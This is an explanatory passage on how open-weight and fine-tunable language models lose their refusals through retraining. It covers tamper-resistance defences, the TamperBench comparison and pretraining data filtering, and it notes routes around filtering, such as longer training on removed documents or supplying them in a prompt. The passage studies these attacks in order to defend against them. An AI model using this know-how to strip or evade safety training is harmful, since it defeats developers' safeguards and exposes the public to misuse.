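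Some companies also offer *hosted fine-tuning*, where the company trains a private copy of the model on examples the customer supplies. This gives customers, including malicious ones, much more control than a prompt does. The company can inspect the examples, test the finished copy and keep its filters running. Inspection alone isn't enough, because training on harmless examples can weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023. An external classifier would still catch some of the resulting answers. A probe might become less accurate, because training changes the internal state it reads, so the company would have to test it again on each copy.

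Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filter and, as Hoscilowicz pointed out, retrain it just as the developer can. The developer's only remaining advantage may be more data, computing power and skill. This matters more because the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones, according to *TamperBench* (2026).

Researchers have tried to make open-weight models *tamper-resistant*, so that retraining can't easily restore harmful behaviour. A model that resisted all retraining would be less risky but also less steerable, because nobody could adapt it to a new task. The aim is therefore a model that people can retrain for harmless purposes but not easily for harmful ones. This is difficult because the developer can't control what happens after someone downloads the weights, and can't distinguish harmless from harmful retraining by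 who is doing it.

Claims that a defence works have been hard to compare because each group chose its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of harm. *TamperBench* describes this as a crisis of evaluation and tests 21 open models, some with special defences, against the same nine attacks. It includes harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks, which matters because a defence should also protect developers who damage a model's safety by accident. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) is more pessimistic about existing defences.

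A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Most safety training teaches a model not to use something it knows, and a short round of retraining can undo that training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed dangerous biological material from its models' pretraining data. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing subject, and a steering vector towards compliance can't supply facts the model never learned. Developers can still prompt, steer and retrain such a model on other subjects, so it loses little steerability there, but it is less useful to biologists with a legitimate need for the filtered material.

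The filtered models withstood more hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried on their own defences. The researchers measure this partly by the number of training steps, and they caution that the comparison is rough because studies use different models, data and settings. The step count measures how much work an attacker has to do, but a high count does not show that the attack is impossible. Someone who has the filtered-out documents could train the model on them for longer or put them in the prompt.
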